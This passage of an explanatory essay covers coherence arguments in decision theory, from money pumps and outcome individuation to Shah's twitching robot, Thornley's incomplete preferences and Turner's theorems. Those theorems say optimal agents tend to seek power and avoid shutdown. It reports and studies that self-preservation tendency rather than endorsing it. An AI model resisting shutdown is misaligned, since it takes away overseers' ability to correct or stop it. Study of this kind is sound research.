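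Other philosophers let the agent's own attitudes determine whether two outcomes differ. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, compare Broome's rule with two others. Under one, derived from James Dreier, two outcomes differ if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Under the other, derived from Philip Pettit, they differ if one has a property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin think these two rules should give the same answers, because the properties people want are their reasons for preferring things. They favour Dreier's rule over Broome's. An outsider can often think of a respectable reason for a strange choice, but that reason does not explain the choice if the person made it for a different one.

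Dreier also argues that transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences after the split. Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome and Rome above the mountains, so transitivity requires him to rank home without cowardice above the mountains. He can never face that choice, because staying at home becomes cowardly once he is offered the mountains. But he can imagine how he would choose if cowardice were not a factor. If he would still go to the mountains, his preferences are intransitive after all. But, as Filipović points out, Herb can have a matching set of imagined preferences. Dreier's rule constrains Herb but does not explain what is wrong with him.

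Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, rejects the demand for a purely formal test of consistency. In one of his examples, a guest offered two pieces of cake takes the smaller one. When a third, larger piece is added, the guest takes the piece refused before, which is now the middle one. This breaks a standard condition on consistent choice, but a guest who is too polite to take the largest piece makes both choices for the same reason. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. If he is right, the theory to which Broome added values could not have managed without them.

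Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescribing outcomes often saves an axiom only by ensuring that it never applies. The diner who likes variety is an example. Described finely, her three swaps involve six different outcomes, so no two swaps share one. Transitivity links only comparisons that share an outcome, so it does not restrict her swaps. They satisfy it, as would any other three choices among six different things.

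Baccelli and Mongin answer by asking whether a redescription can be developed into a proper theory. The traveller's can, because the rule that a change is worth 3 predicts that she will refuse a fee of 4 and pay for only one swap on a single afternoon, and an observer could find either prediction false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly says he would keep the ordinary expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function. The satiation and habit models in the previous section do this, since past meals matter in them only through a stock or a habit level.

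Filipović would describe outcomes coarsely, as things a person can choose and exchange regardless of what else is on offer, and would accept that transitivity is not a universal requirement. His descriptions can still include some history. In an example he takes from Dreier, $100 that a person stole differs from $100 that she was given, whatever the alternatives are. By that standard, curry after curry can differ from curry after soup, because yesterday's dinner does not depend on what the waiter offers today. Maurice's cowardice does not qualify, because it depends on the alternatives. Accommodating a taste for variety therefore requires much less leniency in how outcomes are described than accommodating a dislike of turning things down.

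### A treat, two children and a coin

The past can also matter because of what *might* have happened. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) describes a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, a daughter and a son. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either.

If the only outcomes are "the daughter gets it" and "the son gets it", she violates the independence axiom. The axiom implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them, but she thinks the toss is better.

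The mother also appears to be open to exploitation. Suppose each toss costs her 1 and the daughter wins the first. The son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat outright, so she ought to toss again. If she considers only what can still happen, he is right. She pays for a second toss, and whichever child loses makes the same argument. After ten tosses she has paid 10 and still hasn't given either child the treat.

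But a real mother would tell her son that he has had his chance. She now does what she wanted to do before the toss, which was to toss once and give the treat to the winner. Her choices are dynamically consistent, and nobody can charge her for a second toss. Machina objects that the argument against her presupposes independence, which she rejects. Someone who accepts independence has reason to ignore risks once they are past, and so to treat what might have happened as irrelevant to the value of what did, but the argument requires the mother to do this too.

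Gustafsson disagrees. His money pumps rely on the principle that what is rational at any point in a series of choices depends only on the parts the agent can still reach. He also argues that it is irrational to carry out a plan if, when the time comes, one would on balance prefer not to. That criticism does not apply to the mother, because she prefers to hand over the treat once the coin has landed.

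Both sides could describe her using utility over histories. Suppose she scores a history 3 if a child gets the treat after a fair toss and 0 if a child gets it without one, and subtracts 1 for each toss. Handing the treat over at once is then worth 0, and tossing first is worth 3 − 1 = 2. After the first toss, giving the treat to the winner still brings her total to 2, while a second toss would reduce it to 1. She therefore stops after one toss, and she is maximising expected utility in the ordinary way. She violated independence only when the outcomes left out the toss. Broome's rule should allow the finer description, since fairness is a good reason to care whether a toss took place.

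This creates a problem, though, because the axioms apply to all gambles over histories, including one that guarantees the history in which the daughter wins a fair toss. No fair toss has a guaranteed winner, so nobody could offer the mother this gamble. She has to rank it in imagination, as Maurice does with staying at home and the mountains, and none of her choices could show whether she had ranked it consistently.

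### Offering the whole series at once

These cases suggest a practical test for exploitation, which is whether an agent shown the whole series of trades and its total price in advance would choose it over staying put. Grace's traveller would choose the round trip. The first diner would not pay 3 to have her own curry back, but the second would pay 3 for three changes of dinner. The mother would pay for one toss but not for ten.

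Maurice is a harder case. Suppose he has a ticket for the mountains. A travel agent charges him a fee to exchange it for Rome, a second fee to exchange Rome for a stay at home, and then, by mentioning the mountains again, gets him to pay a third fee for his original ticket. Maurice would have refused the series if he had seen it in advance. Broome says this is like stealing his shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer spoils the stay at home that he has just paid for. Filipović answers that the travel agent has no unfair advantage, and that rationality isn't much practical use if it can't protect Maurice from this.

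But if Maurice knows which offers are coming, he stops at Rome, which he prefers to the mountains anyway. So the test should apply only to a series of offers that the agent would go through with even if it knew them all in advance. Maurice might still pay 1 to stay at home before anyone mentions the mountains, although he could stay for nothing by refusing to go there. He would do this even if he knew the offers in advance, because paying lets him spend the evening at home without being cowardly, unless paying to avoid the mountain offer is itself cowardly.

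A stricter test compares the result with everything the agent could have had. *Rational choice* defines choices as rational if every outcome they allow a series of decisions to reach is one the agent could have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes of the series. The greedy diner in the previous section fails this test because a better plan was available to her, although nobody took anything from her. Gustafsson compares the result only with what the agent would have had by walking away. He notes that in some endless series of offers, even an agent with clearly rational preferences can end up with less than it might have had, so the stricter test would classify too many agents as irrational.

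Both tests assume that the agent has preferences between whole plans, and that these are the same before the series as during it. Suppose someone moves to Paris for good, finds that she hates it and flies home. She would never have bought the round trip in advance, but she isn't incoherent if she has learned something or her tastes have changed. An agent can also pass the tests and still do badly. The shopper who misjudged her own satiation would have approved her whole plan in advance and been disappointed by it. Other agents expect their preferences to change and would pay to bind their later selves, so which plan they prefer depends on when they are asked.

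The tests also assume that choosing a plan as a package is the same as choosing it step by step. A traveller who likes to decide things on the spur of the moment might turn down a return ticket to Paris, then happily buy two single tickets for the same total price. Under the test, she counts as exploited by the airline, which seems wrong. She could reply that spontaneity was part of what she wanted, but then no package can include it, so the test cannot be applied to her. If every agent can make this reply, no agent fails the test, not even one whose only wish is to do whatever it happens to do. Somebody has to decide whether spontaneity is a good enough reason to prefer two single tickets, which is the same kind of judgement that Broome asked for.

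## A robot that only twitches: when every behaviour counts as coherent

A robot jerks its left arm when a lamp is on and its right arm when the lamp is off, and achieves nothing by doing so. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that one can still describe such a robot as maximising expected utility, and that the same is true of any agent, whatever it does. Others had made this observation before, as Grace notes, but Shah used it to argue against a popular argument about advanced AI.

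### A point for every expected twitch

Shah's function looks at the history so far, h, and at the action the robot takes next, a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy takes action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 if it does not

The robot earns a point at every step, and no policy can earn more. It earns these points however the lamp flickers, so its expected utility is also as high as possible, even if the flickering is random. The same construction works for a robot that builds cars and for a diner who keeps paying 3 to get her own curry back.

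Adding up the points can fail to make the policy the best one if the robot affects how long its history lasts. Suppose its battery lasts 100 steps and its policy never recharges it. Twitching to the end earns 100 points. If recharging on the last step would keep the robot going for another 200 steps, a robot that recharged once and otherwise followed the policy would earn 299. A stricter function avoids this by giving a complete history 1 if every action in it matches the policy and 0 otherwise. Twitching until the battery dies then scores 1 and recharging scores 0. If the robot twitches at random, a function that scores all histories equally works, because then no choice is a mistake.

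Shah had roughly this argument in mind. A very capable AI would not let anyone exploit it, so it must be coherent. A coherent agent maximises expected utility, and such an agent pursues its goals relentlessly, which is dangerous if the goals are even slightly wrong. The last step fails because the twitching robot also maximises expected utility and is harmless. The argument needs an extra premise, that the AI cares about how the world turns out. Shah predicted that people would probably build AI systems like that, but no theorem about rational choice implies that they will.

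The axioms still rule some things out. They govern preferences between gambles, and someone who sincerely ranks three histories in a circle violates them, whatever function anyone writes down. But a policy specifies only what an agent does in each situation, which leaves most comparisons between histories undetermined. Shah's recipe chooses those comparisons so that the agent counts as coherent. The construction therefore shows that no one can prove an agent incoherent from its policy alone, but it doesn't show that the robot wants to twitch, or that it wants anything.

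We also cannot use the function to predict what the robot will do, because we have to know its whole policy before we can write the function down. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, which makes the room colder still. If the thermostat's goal is a warm room, it is failing badly. Under Shah's function it is doing perfectly, because its goal was to switch the device on whenever the room got cold. The rewiring could refute the claim that a thermostat will keep a room warm in any circumstances, but no behaviour could count against the claim that it aims to do whatever it does.

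### Households that no shopping record can refute

One might blame all this on the oddity of rewarding an agent for acting like itself. But economists have found a similar gap with much more respectable functions. Kubler (2004), in *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, considers a household that saves and goes shopping over many periods, and whose utility has the form

Vₜ = W(cₜ, Vₜ₊₁)

Here cₜ is the basket of goods the household consumes in period t, and Vₜ₊₁ is the utility of the rest of its life, or the expected value of that utility if the future is uncertain. Economists call these Kreps–Porteus preferences. If W adds a score for today's basket to a discounted Vₜ₊₁, the result is the familiar discounted sum. More generally, W allows the household's tastes today to depend on how good its future looks. Those tastes don't depend on the past, so this is the reverse of the diner's case.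 Kubler also requires W to be smooth and concave and to rise with both inputs, so the household prefers more goods to fewer and a better future to a worse one.

Suppose a household buys only tea and coffee. In January tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and it buys one tea and two coffees for 5. In February the prices swap, and it buys two teas and one coffee, also for 5. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost only 4. A fixed ranking of baskets can't explain this, because each month the household paid extra to avoid what it chose in the other. Kreps–Porteus preferences can easily explain it, since the household has a different future ahead of it in February than in January, and perhaps that changes how it feels about coffee.

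Kubler proves that this excuse always works if there is no uncertainty. Even if an observer knows every price the household ever faced, all its income and everything it bought and saved, the record will fit some function of this kind. The only requirements are trivial, such as staying within the budget, always consuming something and holding no investments at the end. The remaining lifetime utility can differ in every period, so the household never faces quite the same decision twice. In the proof, these differences leave a little slack in the conditions for rational choice, and Kubler makes the utility of an extra pound so small that any contradiction between two purchases fits within the slack.

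Under uncertainty, a limited test is possible again, but only in the household's last period. Suppose that period has two equally likely outcomes, and a separate investment pays out in each. If the first investment costs more, but the household buys more of it and consumes more when it pays out, no Kreps–Porteus function fits, because there is no later period that could explain the choice. The observer has to know that this was the last period the household planned for, since otherwise there are no restrictions on what it might choose.

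Kreps–Porteus preferences are dynamically consistent by construction. If they can fit any record of purchases and savings, no such record can show that someone is dynamically inconsistent. Even if someone keeps postponing a savings plan, a consistent person could have made the same purchases at the same times. Kubler allows that experiments may tell us more, as may evidence that people deliberately restrict their own future choices.

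The theory becomes testable again with one more condition, weak separability, under which the household's ranking of today's baskets may not depend on its future:

W(c, V) = F(w(c), V)

The function w gives each basket its own score, and the future can affect only how much that score matters. The tea and coffee purchases now contradict each other. Kubler shows that such a household must pass a standard test of consistent shopping, which rules out loops like the one between January and February. With only one good, the condition adds no restriction, because a household that prefers more to less can rank baskets in only one way.

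The same remedy doesn't work for the diner, because yesterday's curry makes her rank soup above curry. Weak separability, applied to the past, would let yesterday's curry affect how much she enjoys her dinner but not how she ranks the two dishes. For her preferences to be testable, they need a looser restriction on how history can affect them.

### What a one-day memory cannot explain

A small example shows how much a looser restriction can do. An agent picks A or B once a day for three days. An observer sees the whole plan, such as AAB, and wants to know whether it could be the agent's single best plan. (If ties were allowed, any plan would pass, since the agent might not care what it does.)

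If each option has a fixed score, only AAA or BBB can be the single best plan, just as fixed scores make eating curry every night the diner's top choice. If the scores are equal, all eight plans tie.

If the agent remembers the previous day's choice, a plan's total is a score for the first day's choice plus a score for each step from one day to the next. There are four kinds of step: AA, AB, BA and BB. With the right scores, any of the eight plans can be the single best. The table gives step scores that work for each of the four plans starting with A, where starting with A is worth 10, and starting with B or taking any step not listed is worth 0.

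| Plan | Scores that make it the single best |
|---|---|
| AAA | AA = 1 |
| AAB | AA = 1, AB = 2 |
| ABA | AB = 1, BA = 1 |
| ABB | AB = 1, BB = 1 |

Swapping the letters takes care of the other four. So over three days, a one-day memory excuses everything.

Over four days, a one-day memory cannot explain six of the 16 possible plans. AABA and ABAA both start with A and contain one AA, one AB and one BA, so their totals are always equal and neither can be the single best plan. AABB contains one AA, one AB and one BB. Its total is always exactly halfway between those of AAAB and ABBB, so at least one of those two does at least as well. Swapping A and B in these three plans gives the other three, which fail for the same reasons.

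If the agent has a one-day memory, only ten plans can be the single best, however long the record gets. They are A every day, A every day except the last, A once and then B every day after, B every day except the first and last, strict alternation starting with A, and the same five with the letters swapped. Over thirty days the agent has more than a billion plans to choose from, so almost any thirty-day record would refute the hypothesis that it has a one-day memory and strictly prefers what it did.

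AABA counts as coherent if the agent's preferences can depend on the previous two days. Suppose the agent earns a point for A on the first day, for A after a single A, for B after two As, and for A after AB. The plan AABA earns all four points, and no other plan can. This is Shah's function with h limited to the last two days. The same construction works for any record in which the agent never acts differently after the same remembered past, and with a long enough memory, no two remembered pasts are the same. The test is therefore informative when the memory is short compared with the record. Haskell's memory state is the least an agent needs to remember given its preferences, whereas the question here is how much memory an observer must attribute to the agent for its behaviour to count as coherent.

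The scores must not depend on the date, either. If the agent can prefer A on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday and B on Wednesday, we can explain AABA without memory. Preferences that depend on the date explain a single record as well as memory does, but they no longer do if the observer can also find out what the agent would have done after a different start, as with the diner's fourth night.

### Which utility functions to allow

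Many people reply to Shah that nobody meant to allow functions over entire histories. On this view, the money-pump argument was about states of the world, and a diner who pays 3 to get back her original curry is in the same state as before, only poorer. Shah agreed that the argument works better with this assumption, but he wanted people to state it.

The same exchange recurred in the discussion of Anna Salamon's post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, which was online by the start of 2025. A "VNM-agent", after von Neumann and Morgenstern, has a fixed utility function and always maximises its expected value. One participant, habryka, defended the traditional argument by saying that he would never pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and straight back, unless he really liked riding in taxis. He thereby conceded that enjoying the ride could justify the trip. Steven Byrnes replied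 that the argument works against someone who cares only about the state of the world in the distant future, but anyone else can answer, "OK, but I still want to behave that way."

Restricting utility to states would restore the test, but it would also rule out Phil's taste for variety and the traveller's holiday in Paris. The restriction also works only if the description of a state leaves most things out. A complete description of the workshop would include the scuff marks on the floor, and a function over complete states could reward the robot for leaving exactly the marks that its twitching leaves. So someone still has to decide which features of the world count, just as someone had to decide how to individuate outcomes in the traveller's case.

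Another proposal is to allow only *simple* functions, but an upper limit on length would exclude almost nothing that anyone could build. It would mainly exclude functions that reward policies no physical machine could follow. Most policies are of this kind. Over 300 steps, a robot that may respond differently to every sequence of lamp readings needs a table with about 4 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The twitching robot's policy, however, takes one line to write, and Shah's function for it is hardly longer. Any other policy that fits in a real machine also has a function hardly longer than the policy itself.

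A better test is whether the function is much *shorter than the policy*. "Checkmate the opponent" is short, yet it predicts much of what a strong chess program will do in billions of positions. The diner's satiation stock also does well, because a couple of numbers cover every possible sequence of dinners. The twitching robot's function is no shorter than its policy. By this test, having a goal is a matter of degree, which seems right, though the result depends somewhat on the language used to measure length. Shah himself expected that an AI with an explicitly written utility function would usually behave as if it had goals, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

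Even a short function explains behaviour only together with the agent's beliefs. The thermostat wired to an air conditioner might have the goal of a warm room and a false model of its equipment, or the goal of a cold room and a correct model. Levine reports that nobody can recover both goals and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions, even in principle. Knowing one makes the other much easier to find. Suppose an agent is known to want its patient cured and must choose between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter can vary the probability of the condition, see when the agent switches treatments, and work out how effective it takes each of them to be. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method to a whole causal model of the agent's surroundings, provided that the goal is known and the agent chooses well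 under many such changes.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument about advanced AI than Shah does. Shah accepted that agents nobody can exploit will look like maximisers of expected utility, but denied that this tells us much. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley says nobody has proved the claim that Shah accepted. He defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

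None of the theorems people usually cite fits the definition. Domination doesn't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

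Thornley thinks we should doubt the assumption of completeness. Suppose a diner can have curry with a side dish, plain curry or a concert ticket. She prefers the curry with the side dish to the plain curry, but has no preference between the ticket and either curry. This is a gap in her preferences rather than indifference, because if she were indifferent between the plain curry and the ticket, adding the side dish would make her choose the curry, and it doesn't. Because of this gap, no utility function can represent her preferences.

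A gap in her preferences could let someone exploit her, but it doesn't force her to make the trades that would leave her worse off. She could trade the curry with the side dish for the ticket, then the ticket for plain curry, and end up with something worse than she had. Her preferences don't require the second swap, and Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule she keeps the ticket, because plain curry is worse than the curry with the side dish she gave up. He argues that if she knows which offers are coming, can foresee her own choices and has transitive strict preferences, the rule protects her from every money pump of this kind and never makes her act against a preference.

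The rule makes her choices depend on history, which brings Shah's and Thornley's points together. She might take either the ticket or plain curry if she has no earlier choices to consider, but after refusing the side dish she always takes the ticket. Shah's recipe gives a utility function over histories that this policy maximises. That function ranks every pair of histories and the diner does not, so her preferences violate the axioms even though her behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility.

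Some readers thought Thornley's title unfair. One compared it to accusing everybody who has discussed the impossibility theorems about voting of making an error because their theorems are not real. Thornley answered in *There are no coherence theorems* that he had taken the definition from earlier authors. One can prove weaker results. If an agent will name a price for every swap, and no loop of swaps earns the seller a profit, then the agent cannot strictly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But an agent that can price every swap already has no gaps in its preferences, and avoiding cyclic preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The status of completeness matters more than the quarrel over the word "theorem", and Thornley seems to be right about completeness because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume it as well.

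A follow-up post, *What do coherence arguments actually prove*, discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people come to see how strong these arguments are by doing exercises on how to exploit an incoherent agent. It asks for a way to check that the exercises really lead to his conclusion.

Some researchers have recently started to treat violations of the axioms as a design option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is about building AI systems that are useful but still let people shut them down. These two aims are hard to combine with ordinary utilities that add up. The paper proposes a utility in layers, where a lower layer counts only if the higher ones are tied. If the top layer concerns shutdown and the one below it useful work, then no amount of useful work can make up for the slightest extra risk of resisting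 shutdown. Such an agent violates the continuity axiom by design.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but thinks Shah's argument proves less than people suppose. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it may still make some behaviours much more probable than others. An agent can also look coherent from the outside when it is not.

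Her example is an assistant bot that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. An observer could suppose that the bot likes agreeing to things, or that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if the mechanism inside it just favours having a membership, having a better one and saving money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then the bot is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and competitors that waste less may displace it.

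This argument depends on agents having preferences that exist apart from their behaviour, which many definitions of preference do not allow. Grace responds with an example of two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there, while the couple in the second can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple inside agree. She thinks a single agent can contain similar conflicts. That is plausible for people, who often notice that they want incompatible things. It is harder to say what would count as a conflict inside the twitching robot, and if nothing in it resembles a preference, the argument doesn't apply.

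Grace also expects the pressure to favour agents with recognisable goals. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to come to prefer one particular sequence of red and blue balls, even though that would make it just as coherent. With a settled rate, it also stops undoing its own work, so it gets more of what it already wanted. Grace says these are guesses, and she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still violate the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes, just as cautiously, that there is some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, if it has some goals to start with.

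Levine similarly argues that we should expect agents to look like maximisers because competition eliminates those that pay to trade in circles. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, has an explicit objective built in. But an agent trained this way need not adopt the reward as its own goal, and often doesn't in situations unlike those in training.

Selection of this kind need not always favour expected utility. In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Salamon suggests that there may be several stable ways for a mind to be organised, and offers a market economy as a possible example, an idea she credits to Scott Garrabrant. If some people fear a flood and buy sandbags, they have less to spend on other things even if the flood never comes. What the economy produces in a dry year therefore depends on whether a flood was possible, which violates independence,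 yet economies still grow more powerful. Salamon calls this only a maybe-example because she knows of no theory of how an economy would protect itself from thieves and invaders, though she knows of none for expected utility maximisers either. Another participant suggested treating the pressure towards coherence as one of several that shape a mind, alongside limited computing power and the advantages of being easy to cooperate with.

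No one is under this pressure merely because her preferences depend on history. Grace mentions an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, and she agrees that it has no reason to change, because it isn't incoherent. Its owner might have a reason to change it, though. If he would never give thirteen blue balls for a red one, and his agent gives fifteen every Tuesday, the two of them together are wasting blue balls.

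## An agent that flips pixels: which preferences make survival and options useful

Omohundro's chess-playing robot resists attempts to switch it off because, once off, it would play no more chess. An agent that scores whole histories might have no such reason to resist, since its utility function could rank an early end above everything else. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, worked out how unusual such a function would be. In his example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that its later moves don't change the image. After any other first move, it keeps control until the end.

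### Counting the futures

A small version has four pixels, all white at the start, and three moves. If the agent flips pixel 1, the image then stays as it is, so only one sequence of images can follow. If it flips pixel 2, it has four choices for each of the second and third moves, and each combination produces a different sequence, so 16 sequences can follow.

Suppose the agent's utility depends only on the images, and each of these 17 sequences has a different utility. The agent prefers pixel 1 to pixel 2 only if the death sequence has the highest utility. Whatever the 17 utilities are, if we consider every way of assigning them to the sequences, the death sequence gets the highest one in 1/17 of the assignments. In the other 16/17, a sequence that starts with pixel 2 gets it, so the agent prefers to stay in control. If some utilities are equal, the agent may be indifferent in some assignments,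 but it still prefers death in at most 1/17 of them.

The imbalance grows very quickly. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels and 50 moves, flipping pixel 2 leaves 49 moves with 10,000 choices each, so 10¹⁹⁶ sequences can follow it, compared with one after flipping pixel 1. According to Turner, picking the same atom twice at random from the universe is about 10¹¹⁷ times more likely than finding that a utility function favours death.

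The same reasoning applies when the agent loses only some of its control. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 does not kill the agent but leaves it able to flip only two of the four pixels. In the three-move version, it has 2 × 2 = 4 possible sequences after flipping pixel 1, compared with 16 after flipping pixel 2, so four in five arrangements favour flipping pixel 2.

One reader of Turner's example pointed out that chess programs had already shown something similar. In an old experiment, a program gave every position a random score and played against itself, and the side that looked further ahead consistently won. That side tended to choose moves that gave it more legal moves later, because a branch that ends in more positions is more likely to contain one with an extreme score. Having many moves available also helps in real chess, so the program played better than one would expect from random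 scores.

### When the agent's own moves count

Suppose that the agent's utility can also depend on which pixels it *tries* to flip. After it dies, it still makes moves, but they have no effect. It can choose pixel 1 twice, or pixel 3 and then pixel 2, and so on, so there are 16 possible histories after death as well. If a utility function favours pixel 1, swapping the utilities of the 16 histories after pixel 1 with those of the 16 after pixel 2 gives a function that favours pixel 2. The same swap turns any function that favours pixel 2 into one that favours pixel 1, so exactly as many arrangements favour death as favour staying in control. Turner concludes that functions of this kind produce no instrumental convergence, and that the best behaviour for a randomly chosen one will tend to look like random twitching.

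Leaving actions out of the utility function breaks the symmetry. The 16 histories after death all contain the same images, so a function that depends only on images must give them the same utility, and together they have only one chance of being the best. The 16 histories after pixel 2 contain different images, so each keeps its own utility. The two groups' utilities can't be swapped, because that would give different utilities to histories with identical images.

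Turner also considered rewards for single states, as in a Markov decision process. After its last move, the agent keeps the final image forever, so its long-run average reward depends only on that image and on whether the agent is alive. With four pixels and 50 moves, about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences of images can follow a flip of pixel 2, but they end in only eight different images, because 50 flips cannot leave an odd number of pixels black. (Turner counted all 16 possible images.) The agent still has a reason to stay alive, but a much weaker one.

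| Utility depends on | Distinct futures after pixel 1 | Distinct futures after pixel 2 | Arrangements that favour pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and the agent's own moves | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Half |
| The sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | All but one in about 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The final image | 1 | 8 | 8 in 9 |

History dependence alone therefore doesn't remove instrumental drives. If anything, an agent with arbitrary preferences over everything it will ever see has more reason to stay in control than an agent that collects rewards for states. That reason disappears only when the arbitrary preferences also cover the agent's own actions. A diner who hates ordering curry and getting soup cares about her own actions too, but her preferences aren't completely arbitrary, and she still has a reason to want the restaurant to stay open.

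The result also depends on the dead agent continuing to choose pixels, which is an odd feature of the example. If death stopped it from acting, only one history could follow pixel 1, even for a utility function that included actions, and the count would again be 16 to one. The twitching robot from the previous section could be indifferent to losing all influence over its surroundings, but it is less clear that it could be indifferent to losing its arms.

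Actions and observations are also hard to separate. Turner notes that a utility function that includes actions can be turned into one over observations alone by adding the agent's last action to its next observation. A robot with a camera pointed at its own arm already observes its actions in this way. The important question is therefore whether losing control reduces the number of futures to which the agent can give different utilities.

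### What a second option is worth

Satiation and a taste for variety usually depend on what the agent has eaten, seen or done for fun, so they resemble preferences over images more than preferences over twitches. But the counting argument does not cover them directly, because it is about all rearrangements of an agent's utilities, and most rearrangements of the diner's utilities could not come from satiation. For example, one might make soup, curry, curry, soup her favourite plan and the same plan with one night changed her least favourite.

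We can instead check a single case with Phil's fatigue formula from *Groundhog Day*. A day out has a basic value of 10 and a day in bed 1. Suppose that before the loop begins, Phil can either lock himself into going out every day or keep both options. Without fatigue, he would go out every day anyway and average 10, so keeping the option of staying in bed is worth nothing to him. With a fatigue of 1, either option alone averages 0 in the long run, while an even split averages 2.75.

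| Fatigue | Best average, days out only | Best steady average, both options | Value of the second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.05 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

A taste for variety thus gives Phil a reason to protect an option ten times worse than his favourite, if he tires quickly enough. The diner, whose satiation fades between dinners, gains much less. Being able to order soup raises her best total over four nights from 2.41 to 2.55.

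Further options are worth less and less. Suppose that Phil has several different ways to spend a day, each with a basic value of 10, and a fatigue of 1. His best steady plan divides the days equally among them. With n options, he averages

10 × (1 − 1/n)

The second option raises his average from 0 to 5, the third raises it to 6.67, and the tenth adds only 0.11. More of the same option adds nothing. Extra tickets to the same fair would not help him, because how much he tires of it depends on the number of days he spends there. Satiation therefore limits the value of quantity, and this limit matters more for agents whose needs can be filled.

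The economist David Kreps studied the value of keeping options open in a 1979 paper on what he called preference for flexibility. His agent chooses a menu now and will pick one dish from it later. She may prefer a menu with steak and chicken to a menu with either alone, although she will eat only one of them, because she doesn't yet know which she will want. Kreps placed two conditions on how she ranks menus. Adding dishes never makes a menu worse. And if adding certain dishes to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a longer version of that menu gains her nothing either. Her ranking then has the form

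V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s)

Here A is the menu, x is a dish on it, and s is a mood she might be in later. She takes the value of the best dish for each mood and adds up these values.

Phil knows what his future moods will be, because he causes them by going out. But his ranking of sets of options under the fatigue formula meets both of Kreps's conditions, so a formula of the same kind can represent it. An observer who knew only which sets he preferred could not tell whether he was unsure what he would want or knew that he would get tired of things.

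Phil's choices inside the loop also don't show whether he wants it to continue, because they would stay the same if every day were worth 4 less. The even split would then average −1.25, and he would be better off if the loop ended tomorrow, assuming everything after it is worth 0. His taste for variety makes a second option valuable while the loop lasts, but it doesn't make him want the loop to continue.

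### Rewards are not goals

The pixel example grew out of theorems about reinforcement learning. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied finite Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state roughly as the reward an agent starting there could collect by acting optimally, averaged over a range of reward functions. They say that one action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for any reward function, at least half of the rearrangements that favour one of the two actions favour the first.

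Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with the usual rules but without the usual score. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and the game stays on its final screen for ever. If he goes right, he can still reach thousands of other final states. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, although few of them resemble the real score. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so the theorems imply that optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown too.

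This is slightly different from saying that agents tend to seek power. In a small environment in the appendix, one move leads to a more powerful position than another, but it is optimal for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions. A position can keep many options open and still be a detour for most goals.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* does not assume that agents act optimally, since real agents rarely do. It requires only that an agent can be *retargeted*, meaning that changing some setting redirects it from one outcome to another. Suppose Pac-Man can end the game with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. An agent that maximises utility goes to the ghost, but swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry sends it to the cherry. An agent that always chose the worst ending could be redirected in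 the same way. Since two of the three endings require Pac-Man to survive the ghost, most settings keep him alive with either agent. The theorem does not cover an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its settings are.

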